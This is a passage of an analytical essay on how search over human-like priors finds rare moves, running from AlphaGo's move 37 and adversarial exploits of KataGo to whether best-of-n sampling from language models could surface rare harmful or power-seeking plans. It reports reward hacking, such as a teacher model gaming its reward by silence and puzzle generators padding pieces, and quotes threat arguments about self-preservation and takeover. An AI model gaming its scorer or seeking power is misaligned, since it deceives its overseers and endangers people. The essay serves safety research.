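| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

KataGo's developer had suspected that the weakness arose because the older kind of network judged the safety of groups too locally. But the transformer has the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose a mistake, because its opponent makes the same one.

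These experiments tested KataGo more harshly than Lee tested AlphaGo in Seoul. The adversaries trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days against a fixed version of KataGo, while Lee had three games to study. KataGo's win rates against ordinary opponents are not in doubt. But it had these errors before anyone looked for them, despite being far stronger than the version of AlphaGo that played move 37, and human Go players who used it every day for years had not exploited them.

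### How much more search repairs

In every comparison in the table that changes only the amount of search, the victim that searches more loses less often. But searching about 2,400 times as much, with ten million simulations instead of 4,096, reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. At ten million, a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The last two figures for the 2022 network, 82% and 72%, come from 50 games each, so the gap between them is five games and could easily be chance.

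Given the structure of the tree, gains from more search should be slow. If a search gives half its simulations to one move at each step, ten times as many simulations extend that line by a little over three moves, and 2,400 times as many extend it by about eleven. That is enough when the evaluator's mistake becomes visible within those extra moves. It helps little when the evaluator is wrong about every position along the way and the priors steer the search away from the refutation.

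More search can fix some mistakes. One of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round defender won 81% of games when the defender used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Another adversary, trained for longer against the same defender, still won 42% when it used 65,536.

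## Search kept close to human play, and search without human data

AlphaGo's priors came from human games and its value estimates from self-play, so the match in Seoul can't show whether learning from human games helped or hurt the program. The comparison is easier with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, and several Meta AI programs, whose scoring penalizes departures from human play.

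### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017. DeepMind gave it only the rules of Go, and it learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. A single network supplies both the priors and the value estimate, and the program uses no rollouts.

For each move of a training game, AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Training then adjusted the network's weights to reduce

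(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing large. Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the result the network predicted. π(a) is the share of simulations that the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the network's prior for that move. The first part improves the value estimates, and the second pulls the priors towards the search's choices.

AlphaGo's priors never changed in this way. Suppose a search gives 30% of its simulations to a move with a prior of 0.1%. AlphaGo Zero's network is trained on this result, so it gives similar moves a higher prior next time. AlphaGo's human-imitation network would give a similar move 0.1% again, and the search would have to rediscover it.

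This only helps if the search looks at the move at least once, so during training DeepMind mixed random noise into the priors at the top of the tree, making each one 75% the network's number and 25% noise. The noise is close to zero for most moves and large for a few, which differ from search to search. With 325 legal moves, it lifts a given move from 0.01% to above 1% in about one search in 45. With the 2016 paper's constant and the same favourite as before, a move with a prior of 1% gets its first visit after about 60 simulations, compared with 19,000 at 0.01%. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero also picked its move at random, in proportion to the number of simulations each move had received, so it sometimes played its second or fifth choice and learned how that turned out.

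To see what human games would have added, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on the KGS games. The program that used it was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professional moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network and 51.3% for a larger self-play network trained for 40 days.

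The more surprising result is that a network trained without human games matched 49% of professionals' moves, which means much of human convention must be good play. The human-trained network's extra five percentage points probably come largely from habits that do little to win games.

This comparison doesn't isolate the priors, because the human-trained network also learned its value estimates from human games. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about how good those estimates were. According to the text, the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but in the table its average squared error is 0.207, compared with 0.177 for the self-play network. Always predicting an even game would score 0.25. The table is probably right, since the larger self-play network scored 0.180, close to the smaller one's 0.177.

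Silver and colleagues rated their programs at five seconds per move:

| Program | Role of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Supplied the priors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Supplied the priors | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Starting point for self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

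After three days of training, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had played in Seoul, by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's TPU chips against 48. Most of the difference probably came from changes in network design rather than from training without human games. When DeepMind trained several kinds of network on the same self-play games, a more modern design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Together these gains come close to the whole gap of 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

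AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, so starting from human play doesn't limit a program to human strength if self-play can then change its priors. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. But Master also kept AlphaGo's handcrafted inputs and rollouts, so the human games may not have caused that loss either.

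AlphaGo Zero also arrived at some human conventions without learning from human games. Silver and colleagues chart when five common joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners, first appeared in its three-day training run. After ten hours the program's favourite corner move was a weak one. After 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a stone placed deep in an enemy corner, in a form that professionals also use. Later it came to prefer a previously unknown variation. Silver later said that the program found all the human joseki and then discarded some, such as a "knight's move pincer" sequence, but the paper documents only the five.

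AlphaGo Zero learned the game in a different order from people. Beginners learn ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, in their first lessons. AlphaGo Zero learned them much later than other parts of the game. A prior trained on human games would have supplied that knowledge from the start.

### Penalising departures from human play

Grill and colleagues showed that AlphaGo's search penalizes moving away from the human prior. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) used this penalty deliberately to build programs that play well and play like people.

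In chess and Go they ran ordinary tree search with 50 simulations per move and varied the constant c in the PUCT rule. A large c keeps the search close to the prior, and a small one makes it rely more on the values. The priors and values came from human games, without self-play. The Go network learned from about 73,000 professional games played between 1900 and 2014, and the test games came from 2015 and 2016. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the program's first choice was the human's move.

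| Constant c | Chess, players rated 1900–1999 | Go, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

At some settings, a program with a little search won over 90% of its games against the network alone and also predicted human moves more accurately. This is probably because people look ahead too, which pure imitation only partly captures. In chess, search improved prediction more for stronger players, and the best c was smaller for them, which fits this explanation. Below c = 1, the search started to choose moves that people don't play, and its accuracy fell below that of the network alone.

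None of these settings could have produced move 37, because its prior was so low that it would almost certainly have received none of the 50 simulations. Search over a human prior can therefore make a program stronger without making its moves more surprising.

Tree search doesn't work in games where players move at the same time, so for Diplomacy Jacob and colleagues wrote the penalty out. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres and reveal their orders simultaneously. In the "no-press" version they may not talk to each other. Each player i in the program's planning tries to maximise

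u(π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

where π is the player's policy, u(π) is its expected score against the other players, and τ is the human-imitation policy, which the paper calls the anchor. λ sets how much a departure from human play costs. With λ = 0 only the score counts, and with an infinite λ the player copies humans exactly.

When the scores are fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score. Suppose humans choose one action half the time and another once in 10,000 times. The program will choose them equally often only if the rare action's expected score is higher by λ · ln(5,000), or about 8.5λ. At λ = 0.1 the required gap is 0.85, which is practically impossible because the seven players' scores add up to 1 and average 0.14. At λ = 0.001 the required gap is less than 0.01.

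AlphaGo's search needs a margin of only about λ to favor a rare move, because it penalizes neglecting popular moves. The Diplomacy version reverses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it penalizes playing moves that people avoid, and the penalty grows as the moves get rarer. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form of the penalty mattered little for their aims of predicting people and winning games. However, it matters a good deal for finding moves that people rarely play.

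On each turn, their program also considered at most 30 actions per player, chosen from those the human-imitation policy rated most likely. It could not choose an action outside that list, whatever the value of λ.

At λ = 0.1 the program predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001 it was less human-like than at 0.1, but it beat unpenalised search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. In a mixed pool of eight programs it averaged 32.9%, against 31.3% for unpenalised search and 7.9% for imitation alone. The first two averages each have a standard error of 0.7 points, so the lead over unpenalised search is suggestive at best.

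### Diplodocus

Staying close to human play can raise a score in Diplomacy, although AlphaGo Zero did very well at Go without human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference by the kind of game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play moves towards a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent. Diplomacy has seven players who can help each other, so success depends on what the others expect, and self-play may settle on conventions that no human shares.

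Results from an earlier program, DORA, support this. Trained without human data, DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, it played well against copies of itself but badly against other players.

Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues' program, also learned by self-play, but with the penalty in place. When it plans, each player draws a new λ from a range of values on every round. A player with a high λ sticks to human habits, and one with a low λ mostly goes for points. Diplodocus plans as if the others came from this mixed population, and then plays with a low λ itself. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds a similar penalty to self-play for driving, where a program also has to fit in with people.

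Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six humans, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

Diplodocus still did things that experienced players avoid. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who worked with Meta on a related program, described several to Dharna and colleagues. Germany is traditionally an army power, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets in the early game, which left its western border open to France. Most French players didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German navy. As England, it once abandoned its whole homeland and so could build no new units, but it later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

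Dharna and colleagues find these strategies surprising because the program's training relied heavily on human play, but the parallel with move 37 is weaker than it looks. Zijlstra gives no probabilities and calls the all-in German opening something people "get trained out of" with experience. If so, less experienced players choose it, and a network trained on a wide range of players could have given it a fairly high prior. With a low λ, a modest advantage would then be enough for the search to choose it.

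Zijlstra also gives a reason for low priors that hardly comes up in Go, which is that experienced players hold back because they want consistent results. Zijlstra thinks they could raise their average score by copying Diplodocus, but doesn't want to risk ruining a game that would otherwise go well. A human-imitation policy can't distinguish options people think are bad from those they find too risky. A program that maximises its average score will choose a risky option if it scores better on average, even if its users don't want the risk.

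### When a prior overrides the right answer

Like fixed human priors, priors learned from self-play can get in the way of good moves. In Leela Chess Zero, they sometimes override a winning move that the network has found.

Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles of this kind, which they call forgotten, by reading out the move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each of its 15 layers. About 87% involved a sacrifice, in which a player gives up pieces for a later gain. In 68% the network switched to a quiet move. The network still showed internal signs of lookahead, such as traces of its own move after next.

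Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they changed the network's internal activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. That is good evidence that caution suppressed the winning moves, although the test covers only one network. It doesn't show that caution is a mistake in ordinary games, where most sacrifices just lose a piece and brilliant ones are rarer than in puzzle collections.

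When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so the training goal was not at fault. Such positions had probably never come up in training, so the network favored moves that usually work. Leela's full engine also solves these puzzles with enough search, but it needs more than it would with the priors from the second-to-last layer. In puzzles that the network already gets right, the final layer's priors reduce the search needed.

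Any prior reduces the search needed for ordinary decisions and increases it for exceptional ones. In a game like Go or chess, enough search with a good evaluator can still find the exceptional ones. A human prior also stays wrong in the same places until someone retrains it. In Go, its benefit was a head start that AlphaGo Zero made up in a day. In Diplomacy, and probably in driving, success depends partly on what other people expect, which a human prior captures and more self-play doesn't.

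### Human play after AlphaGo

The human prior is also a snapshot, because people learn from the programs. Shin and colleagues measured this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), using 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. (The lead author is not the player Shin Jinseo.)

They scored each move by comparing it with a strong program's top choice. A matching move scored 100, and any other move lost one point for each percentage point by which its chance of winning was lower. They defined a game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that led to a position not in their database, so a game that reached a new position at move 21 had a novelty of 39.

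According to Scientific American, the quality of human players' decisions stayed nearly flat for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Their moves became more novel at the same time. Before AlphaGo, new moves contributed less to decision quality on average than familiar ones, as one would expect if most unusual moves are bad. Shin and colleagues found that afterwards, more novel play was associated with better play.

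In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale interprets the same data as a sign that professionals have barely improved. The gains appear only in the first 60 moves of a game that usually lasts around 240, and the 2023 study looked only at those 60. Early moves are mostly memorised joseki, so players may simply have memorised the moves the programs choose.

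Shin and colleagues had tested whether memory explained the gains. They argued that if it did, the gains should disappear once a player left the program's recommended line or played something new, but the gains remained. tuesdaybornwhale answers that Go players memorise corners rather than whole boards. By move 21, 99% of whole-board positions are new, but each corner may still follow a familiar pattern. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's own games, the whole-board position from move 7 onward did not appear in a database of 80,000 games, yet by move 36 neither player had made a move that was unfamiliar in its corner.

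This objection seems right about the novelty measure, because counting whole boards makes a game look original when it combines four well-known corners in a new way. It doesn't show that nobody understands the new patterns. The quality score is poor at detecting improvement late in the game, as tuesdaybornwhale notes too. By then one side is often so far ahead that a mistake of several points barely changes its winning chance, whereas early on a single point can change it by 10 to 20 percentage points.

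The dispute matters less for a network trained on human moves, because such a network learns what people play, and both sides agree that professionals now open differently. The cause is probably the open-source programs available since 2017, which anyone can consult at home. One explanation is that these programs show players the reasoning behind a move. The essayist Karlsson doubts this, and the memorisation account doesn't depend on it.

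### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul, starting each game with two extra stones. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention the extra stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose these terms to make the match roughly even, and that programs have strongly influenced how Shin plays.

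Shin Jin-seo lost the first game badly after KataGo surprised him with an early move (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). In the second, he chose a long, well-known corner sequence that settled a large part of the board at once, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls this the first official win by a professional against KataGo, noting the handicap. He won the third by 11.5 points.

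Two wins in three games are consistent with a true winning chance anywhere from about 10% to 99%, so the match is a poor measure of the gap's exact size. It also can't show how much Shin gained from studying with programs, because no earlier champion played KataGo on these terms. The gap is clearly still large, though, because nobody proposed an even game. The first game shows that the programs can still surprise the best human player, who has studied their games for years.

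Human players have had ten years to learn from move 37. Silver said in 2020 that they now found it reasonable and that it had become part of Go knowledge. The 0.0001 probability describes players who had never seen AlphaGo make such a move. It is an open question how much that probability has risen, because the clearest changes in human play are in the corners, while move 37 was played at P10, on the side, where its value depends on the whole board.

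KataGo HumanSL could answer that question if a user gave it the position after move 36 and compared the probability it assigns to P10 for a top professional in 2015 and in 2023. If the 2023 probability were 2%, a program with AlphaGo's published settings and a current human prior would try P10 after about 30 simulations, and few spectators would mistake the move for a transmission error.

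## From Go moves to plans sampled from a human-like model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next word of text that people wrote. This makes them models of human behaviour, much as AlphaGo's policy network was a model of Go players. In best-of-n sampling, a user can ask one for a plan 10,000 times, score the answers and keep the best. If move 37 is evidence about search over imitations of humans in general, it should be evidence about the plans this procedure finds.

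The inference has four steps:

1. A model of human behaviour gives some probability to effective options that people rarely take.
2. Selecting among the model's outputs by how well they work finds those options.
3. AlphaGo did this when it played move 37.
4. Heavy selection among plans from a human-like model will therefore reach unusual, effective plans, possibly including seizures of power.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes closest to making this argument. It gives two reasons to doubt that an AI that only imitated people would stay at human level. Such a model learns from nearly all written sources instead of one person, and computers can search through far more options than people can. The paper cites AlphaGo for the second reason, but as an example of fast search, not of discovering rare moves. It also argues that a model trained on human text will pick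 up human goals, including self-preservation and power-seeking, along with human skills.

Two other sources draw lessons for AI safety from AlphaGo without relying on imitation. Dharna and colleagues start from move 37 and conclude that the same optimisation process, learning from rewards, produces both breakthroughs and harmful exploits. A talk published by the Future of Life Institute uses AlphaGo's whole style of play. Professionals expected a strong opponent to build visible territory early, but AlphaGo didn't, because its goal was only to win.

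*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay from early 2026 about artificial superintelligence, says an AI can accomplish impressive things either by imitating skilled humans or by searching for whatever actions bring about a desired result. It argues that only search makes an AI ruthless by default, and that language models will not get far beyond what people have written because their abilities come almost entirely from imitation. Best-of-n sampling combines the two by generating plans through imitation and picking the one whose results score highest. How dangerous it is depends on how much of its ability comes from each.

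### What makes a plan rare

AlphaGo's network could assign a probability to P10 because P10 was one of 325 legal moves. A plan is a long text, and any particular long text is extremely improbable. If a model gives each word of a 1,000-word plan a probability of 50% on average, the whole text has a probability of about 10^−301. By this measure, even a dull plan of that length is far less probable than move 37.

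The useful probability for a plan is the total for all the texts that amount to the same kind of plan. A network doesn't output this total, but one can estimate it by sampling many plans and sorting them by kind. Estimating a frequency of 0.0001 takes around 250,000 samples. Anyone with enough money can generate that many plans, but nobody could have collected that many games for move 37.

A language model gives every text some probability, so the first step of the inference is trivially true. The rest depends on whether effective unusual plans are probable enough to appear in samples. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a model trained purely to imitate people to generalise beyond their ability. A model that predicts people might do somewhat better, because it could predict what someone more capable than anyone in its data would write, but it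 could not exceed what some conceivable human could do.

Move 37 is within that limit because it was a single unfamiliar choice, of a sort that a professional like Takemiya might have liked. Each bit of selection halves the number of options, so picking a one-in-ten-thousand option takes about 13 bits. A plan that depends on ten independent choices of that kind would take about 133 bits, or about 10^40 draws. Selecting among whole plans can therefore produce one or two such departures from human habit, but not ten.

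*Foom & Doom 2* uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much imitation contributes. An untrained network has a 10^−50 chance of answering a hard request for a mathematical proof correctly. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, training on ratings raises it to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. On these numbers, imitation supplies about 156 bits and the later training about 8, but those 8 bits turn a model that nearly always fails into a useful one. Best-of-10,000 sampling supplies up to 13 bits, so with a perfect scorer it would almost always find a correct proof among answers from the model trained only to predict text.

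An imitation model also gives a small probability to actions humans would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation doesn't know enough to rule such actions out, so it must give them some probability. Simple behaviours get more of this probability than complicated ones. A rare plan from a language model may be one few people would think of, or it may just be an error in how the model imitates people.

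Go players avoid a move because they think it is bad, and they are usually right. People avoid some plans because the plans would fail, but they also avoid illegal or cruel plans, some of which would work. Many people who could profit from fraud, for example, never commit it. A scorer that measures only results does not penalise a plan for being illegal or cruel, so it will tend to favour such plans when they work. Effective options may therefore be more common among the plans people rarely choose than among the Go moves they rarely play, and some of those plans would be seriously harmful.

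### What it costs to draw them

If a model produces a certain kind of plan with probability p, the chance of getting at least one in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.0001, this is 63% after 10,000 draws and 95% after 30,000. If each plan takes 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) and a million tokens cost $10, then 10,000 plans cost $300, not including the cost of scoring them.

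The cost rises quickly if the plan needs two such steps. If they are independent, the pair has a probability of one in 100 million, so a 63% chance of seeing it takes 100 million draws, which cost $3 million. But if the scorer can judge each step separately, one can draw 10,000 first steps, keep the best, and then draw 10,000 second steps. These 20,000 shorter draws cost about $300 and find both steps 40% of the time. Raising that chance to 63% takes about 32,000 draws. With three rare steps, a 63% chance takes a trillion draws of whole plans, or a few tens of thousands of draws if each step is judged separately.

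Assuming that the two steps are independent may be too pessimistic. Someone who has thought of an unusual first step is often likely to think of the second, because the same idea produced both. The joint probability of the two steps might then be not far below 0.0001, so finding such a plan by sampling whole plans would take far fewer samples.

Searching step by step requires a scorer that can identify a good first step before the rest of the plan exists. AlphaGo could do this because its value network estimated how good P10 was before Black's later moves were decided. Many first steps are hard to judge that way. In chess, a scorer that judged each move by the pieces left on the board would always reject a sacrifice, because it looks like a blunder until the follow-up. The first step of a long plan, such as hiring a particular person, may seem unimportant.

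AlphaGo's search tried every legal move in turn, but random draws from a language model mostly repeat common ideas. If half of the model's plans are of one kind, about 5,000 of the 10,000 draws are wasted on that kind. Asking the model for twenty plans that differ from each other wastes fewer draws, but it also changes the probabilities of different plans, perhaps in favour of those that merely sound original.

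### How far best-of-n moves a model

Researchers measure the change that selection makes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that describes how far AlphaGo's search departs from its prior. To calculate it for best-of-n sampling, rank all possible answers by score, so that a random answer has a rank u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Its density at u is therefore n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this density over the answers that best-of-n chooses gives

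KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

or about log n − 1 when n is large. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Best-of-100 moves a model by 3.6 nats, best-of-10,000 by 8.2, and best-of-100-million by 17.4.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, a shift of 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when draws almost never repeat, as with long plans compared word for word. It overstates the change in how often each kind of plan appears, because kinds do repeat.

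Best-of-n also cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it is under the model. This follows from the exact probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derive. If one in a billion of the model's plans is catastrophic, best-of-10,000 picks a catastrophic plan with probability at most 1 in 100,000, even if the scorer rates catastrophic plans highest.

Searching step by step weakens this protection. If each of two steps is the best of 10,000, a pair of steps can become up to 100 million times as likely as it was under the human-like model. AlphaGo searched move by move. Choosing at each step lets a search use less computation, but it also lets the results differ more from what the human-like model would usually produce, for the same number of draws.

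A modest KL divergence can still allow very inhuman behaviour. Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. A copy of the original model played the student, and another program rewarded the teacher for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

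An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half marks, so the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The teacher used most of its budget early to start this pattern. Staying silent then used little more of it, because the original model gave continued silence a high probability. The teacher did this only some of the time with a 10-nat budget, and much more reliably with 20 nats. When GPT-3.5-turbo judged the transcripts, it preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat one 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat one 89% of the time. The experiment was small, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because that teacher had learned too little.

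A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain even if the model produces it only once in about 22,000 tries. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach the same 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the model overestimated how often people behave this way and the training exploited that error, so a policy can stay close to a model of people without behaving like people.

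### What the scorer lets through

About 300 points were in the tail at move 37. Suppose one of them was good and the evaluator always passed it, but also passed 1% of the bad ones. About three bad points would pass along with the good one, so a random choice among them would be right a quarter of the time. For that choice to be right 90% of the time, the evaluator would have to pass fewer than 0.04% of the bad points.

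AlphaGo could use a less accurate evaluator because its search kept testing the moves that passed. If a second test also passes 1% of bad moves, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, the three bad points fall to 0.03. This calculation fails when the mistakes are related, as with KataGo's blind spots, where the evaluator was wrong about every position along the way.

This problem is worse for plans because the tail is much larger. If one sampled plan in 10,000 is excellent and the scorer wrongly passes 1% of the others, about 100 bad plans pass for each excellent one. Sampling more plans does not change that ratio.

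Keeping only the top-scoring plan can make things worse still, because it selects for the scorer's largest mistakes. Suppose the true quality of a model's plans follows a bell curve. The scorer measures quality perfectly, except that one plan in 1,000 contains a flaw, such as an invented fact, that gives it a higher score than any plan without a flaw. Flawed plans are of average quality. The table shows the quality of the top-scoring plan, in standard deviations above the model's average.

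| Plans drawn | Chance that a flawed plan wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 0 |

Selection improves the plan up to about a hundred draws, but further draws erase the gains. At 10,000 draws, the user gets a plan with a perfect score that is no better than the first one the model would have written. If the flaw were harmful, the selected plan would be worse than that first one.

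In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), which Cohen and colleagues summarise, Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed the same rise and fall. They built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that agreed closely on the model's ordinary answers, then optimised the proxy. The real reward followed roughly an upside-down parabola as the answers moved away from the original model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls this Goodhart's law and illustrates it with an apocryphal factory that made tiny useless nails when its quota was for number and huge useless ones when its quota was for weight.

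Even a very good scorer doesn't remove the problem. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues trained a model on puzzles from the website Lichess. Only 0.22% of the puzzles it generated had a single solution that was also counter-intuitive, meaning that a chess engine found it only after searching deeply. Further training with rewards computed from engine searches raised the rate to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the Lichess puzzles. This reduced the number of draws needed to find one such puzzle from about 450 to about 40.

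This is the best evidence here that selecting by outcome can find unusual, good options in a model that imitates human material. The engine judged each solution far better than any person could, but the score left out some of what the researchers wanted. Without further safeguards, the model produced the same high-scoring puzzle over and over. It also learned to raise its score by adding pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. Feng and colleagues had to filter out near-duplicates, forbid extra pieces and penalise departures from the original model.

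### Choosing less hard

Jessica Taylor proposed one remedy in *Quantilizers* (2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes the worry behind it, that a program told to win money on the stock market would pursue that goal whether or not it caused a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as those humans take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. With q = 1%, a user could draw 10,000 plans and choose one of the top 100 at random.

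A quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm from things the score leaves out is at most 1/q times the harm expected under that distribution. In the example with flawed plans, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks a flawed plan 10% of the time, and the average quality of its choices is about 2.4. That is slightly better than the best of 100 draws, and it does not change with the number of plans the user draws. With q = 0.1%, the quantilizer picks almost only flawed plans, and the average quality falls to zero.

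*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, while a picker who optimised hard might choose only bad ones. But the survey also calls the method risky, because stronger selection seems to improve performance while the danger grows, until the method fails, possibly suddenly. In the example, the failure comes between q = 1% and q = 0.1%, with no warning in the scores.

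A quantilizer's limit on harm also limits its ability to find moves like move 37. With q = 1% and AlphaGo's human-imitation network as its base, a quantilizer could have played move 37 at most 1% of the time, even with a perfect evaluator. To play it reliably, q would have to be one in 10,000, and at that setting every other rare option could also become up to 10,000 times as likely. No value of q allows such moves while excluding equally rare disasters, because the limit depends only on how rare an option is, so some other method has to tell them apart.

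*Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies this to language models. It describes a natural way to build a quantilizer, which is to ask a model trained on human text what a good person would do, draw many answers and keep a high-scoring one. The post concludes that this gains little, since heavier selection weakens the safety guarantee. Very unlikely answers might come from an unwanted character, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Sampling is also inefficient, since 10,000 draws give only 13 bits of selection. In a reply, one reader says the aim is to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, and that training a second model on the selected answers might reduce the computation needed. The same reader thinks the bigger danger is that the training text isn't safe to begin with. *Embedded Agency* raises a similar question about where trusted distributions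 come from.

Prompting is also a form of selection. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) argues that a language model can be seen as a quantilizer whose q equals the chance that a human would have written the prompt. For an elaborate prompt this chance is tiny, so the quantilizer's guarantee is very weak. Someone who asks for the plan of "the most ruthless strategist in history" has selected a part of the distribution far into the tail before sampling any answers.

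### What Go supplies and planning lacks

AlphaGo chose move 37 from a complete list of 325 moves, and its search could examine all of them in about a second. Nobody can list all possible plans, so a plan that the human-like model never produces is never scored. The model therefore matters far more in planning than it did in Go. Move 37 is weak evidence about what such a model can produce, because AlphaGo would have tried P10, the point where it played the move, even if its prior had been no better than chance.

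The rules of Go are exact, so when AlphaGo's search put a white stone at Q10 in reply to P10, it could compute the resulting board with certainty. A planner has to guess how people, companies and governments will react, and the errors compound. If each prediction independently has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of twenty is entirely right only 36% of the time. A planner's judgement can therefore get worse as it looks further ahead, whereas AlphaGo's improved.

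DeepMind could play 30 million games of Go to train a value network because each game took few resources and had no lasting effects. For many plans, people have only a few historical cases to learn from, each under different conditions. Someone who tries to take over a country and fails cannot restore the original conditions and try another way, and the targets also learn from the attempt.

The rules of Go define winning exactly, so although AlphaGo's evaluator could misjudge who was ahead, a win by strange means was as good as any other. The score of a plan nearly always leaves something out, so a planner can meet the stated goal and still fail. Usually the score doesn't measure the result either, because the scorer sees only a description of a plan that nobody has carried out. Choosing the highest-scoring plans from a large number then favours those that read well, since a persuasive description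 is much easier to write than an effective plan.

Go also has an opponent, and AlphaGo's search looked for White's best reply to each move it considered. Best-of-n sampling has no such step unless someone adds it. A scorer that rates only whether a plan sounds likely to work is like a player who never considers the opponent's replies.

### Better evaluators and exact checks

One reply is that language models can score the plans themselves. A capable model can look up facts, detect that a plan relies on an invented law, and simulate the response of a competitor or the police. It can also carry out the first step of a plan, observe the result and revise the rest. Agents already rely on this kind of real feedback in long tasks. The evaluator in Go also improved enormously within a few years, so a weak evaluator today is poor evidence about future ones.

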